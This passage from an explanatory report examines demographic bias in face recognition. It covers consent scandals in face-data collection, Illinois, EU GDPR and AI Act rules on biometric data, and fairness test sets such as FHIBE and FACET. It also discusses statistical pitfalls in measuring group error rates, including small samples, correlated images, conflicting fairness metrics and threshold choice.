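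IBM defended the dataset as a research project open only to verified researchers, according to Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019). Jessamyn West, who found 15 of her images in it, was less worried about her own photograph than about "mission creep", in which permission for one use is treated as permission for another. Andrews and colleagues point out that a Creative Commons licence can release a photographer's copyright but does not give away the privacy rights of the person in the picture.

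### The contractor in Atlanta

Google's 2019 collection for the Pixel 4's face unlock sought out dark-skinned people. Kahn (2019) recounts in *Why Did Google Offer Black People $5 to Harvest Their Faces?* that workers for the recruitment firm Randstad offered Black people $5 gift cards to complete a survey and play a "selfie game". Players followed a dot on a phone while the phone recorded their faces. The workers approached students, homeless people and visitors to an awards show in Atlanta. Many participants later said they hadn't known that the forms they signed gave away the right to use their faces. Some workers told the *New York Daily News* that Google managers had told them to target homeless people, who were unlikely to understand the agreement or talk to the media.

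Google suspended the project and investigated. The company said in a statement published by the television station WTSP that the conduct had violated its training, scripts and policies on voluntary studies. It promised to do such work only on its own sites in future.

Andrews and colleagues say informed consent requires that people have the relevant information, understand it and choose freely. The reported methods met none of these conditions. The game hid the purpose, the explanation was in legal text, and $5 can pressure somebody who has no money. Andrews and colleagues recommend plain-language forms and extra protection for vulnerable people. For a child, that means a guardian's consent and the child's own agreement.

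Subjects also need an easy way to withdraw later. In a crossed design, deleting one person removes one recording from each of the 36 conditions, so the rooms and cameras stay balanced. The team should still recruit a few extra people in each band to allow for withdrawals. Deleting images doesn't undo their effect on a model already trained on them, so the consent form should explain what withdrawal will change.

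### The surveillance objection

Some objections remain even when subjects consent. A system that recognises dark-skinned people more reliably is also a better tool for watching them. PushBlack's *Facial Recognition Aims To Get Better By Using Dark Skin* warned that the consequences might be devastating, because face recognition has long worked against Black people's interests. Andrews and colleagues describe a study that trained a model to distinguish Uyghur, Korean and Tibetan faces. The subjects had given informed consent, but critics feared that the model could be used to surveil Uyghurs in China. The subjects could not consent on behalf of everyone at risk, most of whom would not have taken part in the study.

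One reply is that leaving people out of the training data does not stop cameras from scanning them. Rite Aid's cameras scanned its customers, and the system's mistakes harmed them. A more accurate system would have spared some of them. This argument holds only if the amount of surveillance stays the same, and police or shops may well use a system more once they trust it.

The objection is much weaker for models that don't identify anybody. People miss out on a benefit when a pulse monitor fails on dark skin, and improving the monitor doesn't help the police identify anyone. Someone could still train a face recognition system on the videos if they were leaked or reused, which is a reason to forbid identification in the terms of use and to set a date for deleting the videos.

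A team can also collect images only for testing, as the terms of Google's MST-E dataset require. A test set needs fewer people than a training set, and it can show that a system is unfit for some users without training the system to recognise them. Before collecting a more diverse training set for police face recognition, a team has to decide whether it wants the system to work better.

### Illinois biometric law

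The Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), a 2008 Illinois law, regulates the collection, possession, disclosure and sale of biometric identifiers, including scans of faces and hands. It requires the person's consent even for public images. People can sue for damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional one.

A 2024 amendment limits each person to one recovery instead of one per scan. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied this limit to cases already pending when the amendment passed, as Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains. If a team recorded the 120 people of the crossed design in Illinois without valid consent, and each recording counted as a negligent scan, damages would be $120,000 under this limit instead of $4.32 million.

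Illinois residents whose pictures were in the Diversity in Faces dataset sued IBM, FaceFirst, Microsoft, Amazon and Google in 2020. Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld* reports that IBM argued that the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) excludes photographs, but the judge was not persuaded. Measuring faces in photographs can therefore bring a dataset under the law.

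The cases against IBM and FaceFirst ended by agreement. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* explains that Microsoft and Amazon won theirs because BIPA does not apply to conduct outside Illinois and the relevant events had not happened mainly there. The courts also rejected claims that the two companies had profited unfairly, since neither had used the dataset to improve its face recognition. A court dismissed the case against Google in March 2024, but the plaintiffs amended their complaint and part of it survived. Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias* reports that Google then settled on undisclosed terms. A company that downloads someone else's dataset can evidently face years of litigation, even if it had no contact with the people in it.

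### The GDPR and the EU AI Act

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to special categories of personal data, which include racial or ethnic origin, health, and biometric data used to identify someone. Andrews and colleagues treat all images of faces as biometric data, but under the regulation's preamble, a photograph is biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that allow unique identification. An ordinary photograph of a recognisable person is still personal data, and the ancestry labels in a team's log belong to a special category regardless of what the model does.

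Explicit consent is the simplest legal basis for processing such data, though not the only one. People can withdraw consent at any time and ask to have their data erased. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, which were still going through the legislative process on 1 July 2026 (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

The EU AI Act sets data requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that identify people at a distance. Under Article 10, their training and test data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used, and must reflect the setting of use. Developers must also look for harmful biases and take steps to correct them. These requirements are close to a legal duty to plan for people, rooms and cameras, but they don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, moved the high-risk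 deadlines to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

A developer usually needs to know who belongs to which ethnic group to find a gap between the groups. An exception in Article 10(5) of the Act originally let providers of high-risk systems process special categories of data for this purpose. The omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), replaced it with a new Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and developers and users of other AI systems. These other systems include face unlock, since the Act does not treat merely confirming somebody's claimed identity as high-risk. The article lets these additional organisations look for bias but does not oblige them to. It already applies, so that developers of high-risk systems can prepare for their delayed duties.

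In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies had urged lawmakers to keep the exception narrow and strictly necessary, as the National Law Review reported. The final text allows the processing only under six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough to find and correct the bias.
2. The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
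3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
4. No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

Under the first condition, the exception permits the use of real people's sensitive data only if synthetic faces could not reveal the same bias, so the quality of synthetic faces matters legally as well as technically. The fourth and fifth conditions make the exception a poor basis for a lasting test set. A team that wants to share its labelled recordings with outside researchers, or keep them to test next year's model, will need another legal basis, most likely the subjects' explicit consent.

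## Testing on people the model has never seen

To find out whether more varied training data helped, a team needs to train two versions of its model, one with images of new subjects added and the other with the same number of extra images from its old sources, and test both on the same unseen people. Without the second version, the team can't tell whether an improvement came from the variety or from having more images.

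The team can first test the model on people held out of its own collection. But the same recruiters and recording staff worked on the training data, so a public test set made by another team is a more independent check.

### Four public test sets

Meta, then called Facebook, released the first of these sets, Casual Conversations, described in *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021). A second version followed. Meta also made FACET, described in *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023). Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) appeared in *Nature* in November 2025. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the other three.

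| | Casual Conversations | Casual Conversations v2 | FACET | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3,011 | 5,567 | About 50,000 | 1,981 |
| Material | 45,186 videos | 26,467 videos | 31,702 images | 10,318 images |
| Places | Five US cities | Seven countries | Worldwide, about half Europe | 81 countries or areas, 45% Africa |
| Cameras | Not stated | Recording set-up labelled | Not stated | 785 models |
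| Skin labels | Fitzpatrick, by raters | Fitzpatrick and Monk, by raters | Monk, by raters | Fitzpatrick, self-reported |
| Age and gender | Self-reported | Self-reported | Judged by raters | Self-reported age and pronouns |
| Consent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, with a right to withdraw |

FACET has by far the most people, but it doesn't identify which images show the same person. Its photographs come from SA-1B, a large public collection that Meta built to train an image-segmentation model. A developer who has trained on SA-1B therefore can't treat the people in FACET as unseen.

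Three raters judged each person in FACET, and each rater chose at least two neighbouring Monk skin tones, so one person can count under several tones. Even with this overlap, only 6% of the people count under tone 9 and 3% under tone 10.

### Skin type and lighting in Casual Conversations

Each participant in the first Casual Conversations set made about 15 one-minute videos. Eight raters judged the participants' skin types, and annotators marked which videos had dim lighting. Hazirbas and colleagues used a smaller version, with two videos per person, to test three programs that classify gender. The table gives the programs' precision, which is normally the share of a program's answers that are right.

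| Program | Types I–IV | Type V | Type VI | Bright videos | Dark videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levi & Hassner | 48–57% | 35.9% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 38.1% |
| LMTCNN | 50–59% | 38.6% | 39.7% | 41.4% | 41.8% |
| LightFace | 56–62% | 41.9% | 41.7% | 44.3% | 43.9% |

Hazirbas and colleagues conclude that precision is drastically lower on skin types V and VI, by more than 20% on average. For example, LightFace's precision falls 18 percentage points, from about 60% to 42%. The size of this drop is doubtful. About two thirds of the participants have types I to IV, so LightFace's precision over all bright or all dark videos should be well above 44%.

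A likely explanation is that the figures are averages over every gender label present in a group. The dataset has four such labels (male, female, other and not available), but these programs can output only the first two. A program with 90% precision on both men and women would then score 60% in a group with three labels and 45% in a group with four, so a single person with a fourth label could lower a skin type's score by 15 points.

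The results on deepfakes, videos with artificially altered faces, don't have this problem. Hazirbas and colleagues examined the answers that the five winning programs from a deepfake detection contest gave on 4,945 videos. They measured log-loss, which penalises confident wrong answers most. Every program had a higher loss on skin type VI than on type I, by 0.055 to 0.118, and four of the five did worst on type VI. Dim lighting changed the loss by at most 0.02 and usually lowered it.

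Hazirbas and colleagues report results for skin type and lighting separately, so their results do not show whether dim light increases the error more for people with dark skin. If dim light raised the error by three points for types V and VI and left everyone else's unchanged, the overall error would rise by only about one point. Every video is labeled for both skin type and lighting, so anyone with access to the dataset could check.

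### How Sony made FHIBE

Xiang and colleagues hired three data companies to find people who would submit photographs of themselves. Participants could send up to ten pictures, including old ones. They reported their own pronouns, age, ancestry and skin type, and described the scene, the lighting and what they were doing. Professional annotators drew boxes around faces, outlined 28 kinds of region, such as arms and jewellery, and marked 33 keypoints, such as the eyes and feet.

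The companies delivered 28,703 images for nearly $308,500, or $10.75 each. Quality checks, legal work and the data platform added about $450,000 in fixed costs. 10,318 images passed the checks, so each published image cost about $74, not counting the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project. Participants' median pay was 12 times the local minimum wage.

Problems with consent or copyright forms ruled out 5,855 images, and signs that the sender might not be the person in the picture ruled out another 3,848. Xiang and colleagues suspect that good pay attracted some of this fraud, especially as the companies paid more for people who were hard to find. They then searched online for pictures of 400 of the remaining subjects, found 14 of them (3.5%) and removed those subjects too. A similar share of the subjects they didn't search for may be doubtful.

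FHIBE may be used only to evaluate fairness and reduce bias, not for ordinary model training, and users may not try to identify the subjects. Subjects can withdraw at any time and keep their pay. When someone withdraws, Sony tries to replace their pictures with similar ones, so tests run a year apart may use slightly different images.

### What FHIBE found

Xiang and colleagues tested existing models on eight tasks:

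- finding people, and finding faces
- locating the joints and other points of the body
- outlining people, and outlining the parts of a face
- deciding whether two faces belong to the same person
- reconstructing a face from a compressed code, and sharpening a low-resolution one.

The tests compared groups defined by pronouns, age, ancestry and skin type, alone and in combination. People aged 18 to 29, with lighter skin or with Asian ancestry were more often in the groups with the best results. People aged 50 or over, with darker skin or with African ancestry were more often in the groups with the worst. Gaps were much larger when groups were defined by both skin type and ancestry than by either alone. Some of the increase is expected, because comparing more groups widens the gap between the best and worst results by chance.

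The pattern also depended on the model. RetinaFace, a face detector, did best on women (people who use "she") with type I skin and Asian ancestry and worst on men (people who use "he") with type II skin and African ancestry. Another detector, MTCNN, did best on women with type II skin and African ancestry and worst on men with type IV skin and European ancestry. A team that tested one detector but installed the other could therefore focus its protections on the wrong groups.

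Researchers can use FHIBE's detailed labels to look for possible reasons for a gap. Xiang and colleagues trained decision trees to predict a model's score on each image from the labels, then checked which labels mattered most to the predictions. RetinaFace did worse on men partly because more of them were bald. Programs that outline the parts of a face did worse on older people, largely because of grey or white facial hair. Three face recognition models were less accurate for women, whose hairstyles varied more between pictures. For the last gap, Xiang and colleagues suggest making the model robust to changes in hairstyle instead of collecting more images of women.

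These explanations are correlations, as nobody photographed the same man with and without hair. They are still useful for choosing the next experiment.

Xiang and colleagues also tested two older general-purpose models. CLIP, which matches images with descriptions, chose a gender-neutral description for 69% of men but only 38% of women. BLIP-2, which answers questions about images, gave toxic answers more often for people with darker skin when asked what crime the person had committed.

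### Why FHIBE and FACET disagree

Person detection worked better for lighter skin in tests on FACET but for darker skin in tests on FHIBE. Gustafson and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on FACET. They scored each predicted box by dividing the area it shared with the true box by the total area the two covered. When a score of 0.5 was enough to count as a detection, the detector found 98.4% of people with the lightest skin tone and 96.5% of those with the darkest. At 0.75, the figures were 85.0% and 80.4%. The detector therefore found nearly everyone, but its boxes were less precise for people with darker skin.

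Xiang and colleagues traced much of FHIBE's result to other differences between the images. Detection scores varied with the person's pose, contact such as hugging, the shape of the image and the number of visible keypoints, a measure of how much of the body is in view. When they kept only images with many visible keypoints, Faster R-CNN's scores did not differ significantly between skin types.

This is good evidence that body visibility was confounded with skin type in FHIBE, but weaker evidence that skin type has no effect, because a smaller sample can miss a real difference. It also doesn't explain FACET's result, which may have its own confounders. FACET's raters judged skin tone from the photograph, so a person in shadow could both look darker and be harder to outline.

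FHIBE's images are also easier than many that a product will receive. Subjects tend to be close to the camera and centered in the frame, and the rules excluded filters, heavy blur and faces with fewer than three identifiable landmarks. On an index of visual variety, FHIBE scores 70, compared with 29 and 42 for the two Casual Conversations sets and 94 for FACET. Many models did better on FHIBE than on images from the web, so error rates measured on it are probably lower than those in everyday use. Only 4.4% of its images come from Europe, and participants had to pass a short English test.

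### Small groups and repeated images

Combining age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin type divides FHIBE into 1,234 groups. The largest has 1,129 images, but the median group has only nine. If a model makes no errors on nine images, its true error rate could still be high. With a true rate of $p$, the chance of $n$ correct answers in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

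$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model makes no errors on nine test images, the upper limit on its error rate is 28%. This is a one-sided 95% limit, meaning that a model with a higher error rate would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. With no errors on 100 images the limit is 3%, and with none on 299 it is 1%.

The formula assumes that the images are independent, but FHIBE has about six images per main subject, so nine images may show only two or three people. A model that fails on one picture of somebody is likely to fail on the next. The design effect measures how much this repetition reduces the information in a sample:

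$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{DEFF}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of images per person, and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors on two images of the same person. If $\rho$ is 0, each image counts as a separate observation, but if it is 1, the model gets a person's images all right or all wrong, so a hundred images of that person give no more information than one. With nine images of three people, three of each person, and a $\rho$ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. This reduces the effective sample to 4.5 images and raises the limit on the error rate from 28% to about 49%.

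Video makes the problem much worse. In a test with 50 frames from each of ten people, an error rate of 10% and a $\rho$ of 0.5, treating the 500 frames as independent gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. But the design effect is 25.5, so the effective sample size is about 20 and the correct standard error is 6.8 points.

A team can estimate $\rho$ from its own results, or avoid the formula by bootstrapping. To bootstrap, the team draws people at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has as many people as the original set, including all of a person's images each time that person is drawn. It then recomputes the error and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the recomputed errors shows the uncertainty. Drawing individual images instead would ignore the correlation between images of the same person.

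Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a team compared 1,000 pairs of equal groups, about 50 would differ "significantly" at the usual 5% level. To limit false alarms, Xiang and colleagues excluded groups with fewer than ten subjects and divided the 5% by the number of comparisons. These steps can make their tests miss real gaps in small groups, so a group's absence from their list of poor results does not mean that models work well for it.

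### Brazilian politicians on video

In *UFPR-PEs*, Diano, Biesseck and colleagues (2026) built a face recognition test from public videos of 5,103 elected politicians in Brazil. Candidates declare their own race or colour when they register, so nobody had to guess it from a face. The official categories are white, Black, yellow, Indigenous and *parda*, which has no exact English equivalent and covers 45% of Brazilians.

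The test has 547,519 images, about 107 per person. If $\rho$ were 0.5, the design effect would be 54 and the effective sample size about 10,100 images, or about two per person. Longer videos would hardly help, because under this formula each person counts for at most $1/\rho$ independent images.

Diano and colleagues used one ArcFace network to compare each video image with 70,861 official portraits. They sorted the images by their similarity to the correct person's portrait.

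| Images | Number | Right person ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (similarity of 0.60 or more) | 240,085 | 99.97% |
| Medium | 280,008 | 98.97% |
| Hard (0.30 or less) | 27,426 | 19.10% |

Recognition was nearly perfect for every racial group on the easy and medium images. On the hard images, results were best for white politicians, similar for Black and *parda* politicians, and worst for yellow and Indigenous politicians.

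Diano and colleagues sensibly conclude that gaps between groups must be read together with image difficulty, but their measure of difficulty is partly circular. Images with a low similarity to the right portrait count as hard, and a recognition network ranks portraits by similarity, so these images are bound to produce errors. This also explains why the network did worse than chance at telling genuine pairs from impostor pairs among the hard images. If the network represents one group's faces poorly, more of that group's images will count as hard, and comparing groups within each difficulty level will hide part of the gap. A measure of blur, pose or resolution that doesn't use a recognition network would avoid this problem.

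The results for the smallest groups are also unstable. When the right person might be missing from the portraits, Indigenous politicians had the highest accuracy instead of one of the lowest.

### Ratio, difference and worst-group error

People can disagree about which model is fairest even when they know the exact error rates for every group. The table shows three invented models and two groups.

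| Model | Error on A | Error on B | Worst-to-best ratio | Difference | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5% | 3% | 6.0 | 2.5 points | **3%** |
| Y | 3% | 4% | 1.3 | **1 point** | 4% |
| Z | 10% | 12% | **1.2** | 2 points | 12% |

Each model is best on one measure. Z has the best ratio, although both groups would have far fewer errors with X. X has the lowest worst-group error, but a model with a 3% error on both groups would score the same on this measure. The ratio is most informative for rare and serious errors, such as false matches in a police search, where a difference of a hundredth of a percentage point can leave one group with nearly all the harm.

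With more than two groups, the team must also decide how to combine the gaps. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond base metric*, show that this choice can reverse a conclusion about fairness. Suppose one model has error rates of 1%, 1%, 1% and 4% on four groups, and another has 1%, 4%, 4% and 4%. For both models, the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest is 4 and the difference is three percentage points. The Gini coefficient, described earlier, is 0.43 for the first model and 0.23 for the second, so by that measure the second is more equal, even though three groups have the high error rate instead of one.

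*When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems*, from Fime, a company that tests biometric products, compares 19 fairness measures and similarly concludes that the right one depends on the kind of bias. A team should therefore publish each group's error rate and sample size, and choose its summary measure before seeing the results.

*When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) proposes an index of how much fairness measures disagree. As published, the index compares accuracy, where higher is better, directly with error rates, where lower is better, so measures that agree perfectly can count as disagreeing. The paper's experiment is more useful as an unintended control, because it grouped people by the first letter of their names, which should make no difference to a face recognition system. Accuracy still ranged from 83% (names beginning with S–Z)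 to 90% (A–F). A team should compare its demographic gaps with gaps between arbitrary groups like these, since a gap of the same size may only reflect which people happened to be in each group.

The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of measure. Linghu and colleagues report that the international standard for these tests, ISO/IEC 19795-10, recommends one threshold for all groups. They strongly discourage the common practice of choosing the most accurate threshold for each group separately, because it makes a system look fairer than it would be in use.

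Changing the threshold can reverse which of two models is more accurate. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026) compares ArcFace with FaceNet, another face recognition network. FaceNet had the higher score averaged over all possible thresholds, but ArcFace accepted more genuine pairs at a false match rate of 0.1%. Both results held in essentially every bootstrap sample, so the reversal was not noise. The second result is more relevant to a phone lock, which needs a strict threshold.

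### An audit of vision-language models

General-purpose models that take both images and text can also compare faces. In *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) asked nine open models to rate from 0 to 100 how likely two pictures were to show the same person. They dropped one model because it gave only two different scores, and tested the other eight on the RFW benchmark and on part of IJB-C, a successor to IJB-A.

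The table shows three of the models. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common, so guessing gives about 50%. The other columns compare false match rates between four ethnic groups at that threshold.

| Test and model | Equal error rate | Difference | Ratio | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-C, FaceLLM-8B | 5.1% | 2.0 points | 1.53 | 0.092 |
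| IJB-C, Qwen2-VL-2B | 33.7% | 10.3 points | 1.35 | 0.059 |
| RFW, FaceLLM-8B | 29.5% | 47.8 points | 4.76 | 0.293 |
| RFW, Ovis1.5 | 49.2% | 7.3 points | 1.10 | 0.020 |

On IJB-C, FaceLLM-8B is fairer by the difference and Qwen2-VL-2B is fairer by the ratio and the Gini coefficient, as with the invented models X and Z. On RFW, Ovis1.5 looks fairer than FaceLLM-8B on all three measures because it is close to guessing for everybody. A fairness score means little unless the accuracy appears beside it. (These Gini coefficients omit a correction for the number of groups, so they are a quarter lower than those in the earlier comparison of training sets.)

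The group with the highest error rate also differs between the two tests. White people had the highest equal error rate with five of the eight models on IJB-C, while African people had the highest with all eight on RFW. These rates use a separate threshold for each group, so they may not match what users would experience.

The IJB-C sample is too small to compare groups at low false match rates. It has about 670 comparisons between African people, including genuine pairs, so a false match rate of 0.1% would produce less than one false match on average. At that setting, several models had no false matches in at least one ethnic group, which makes the ratio infinite. Öztürk and colleagues tested only models with up to eight billion parameters, and much stronger ones now exist, so the audit is weak evidence of how the best current models would treat these groups.
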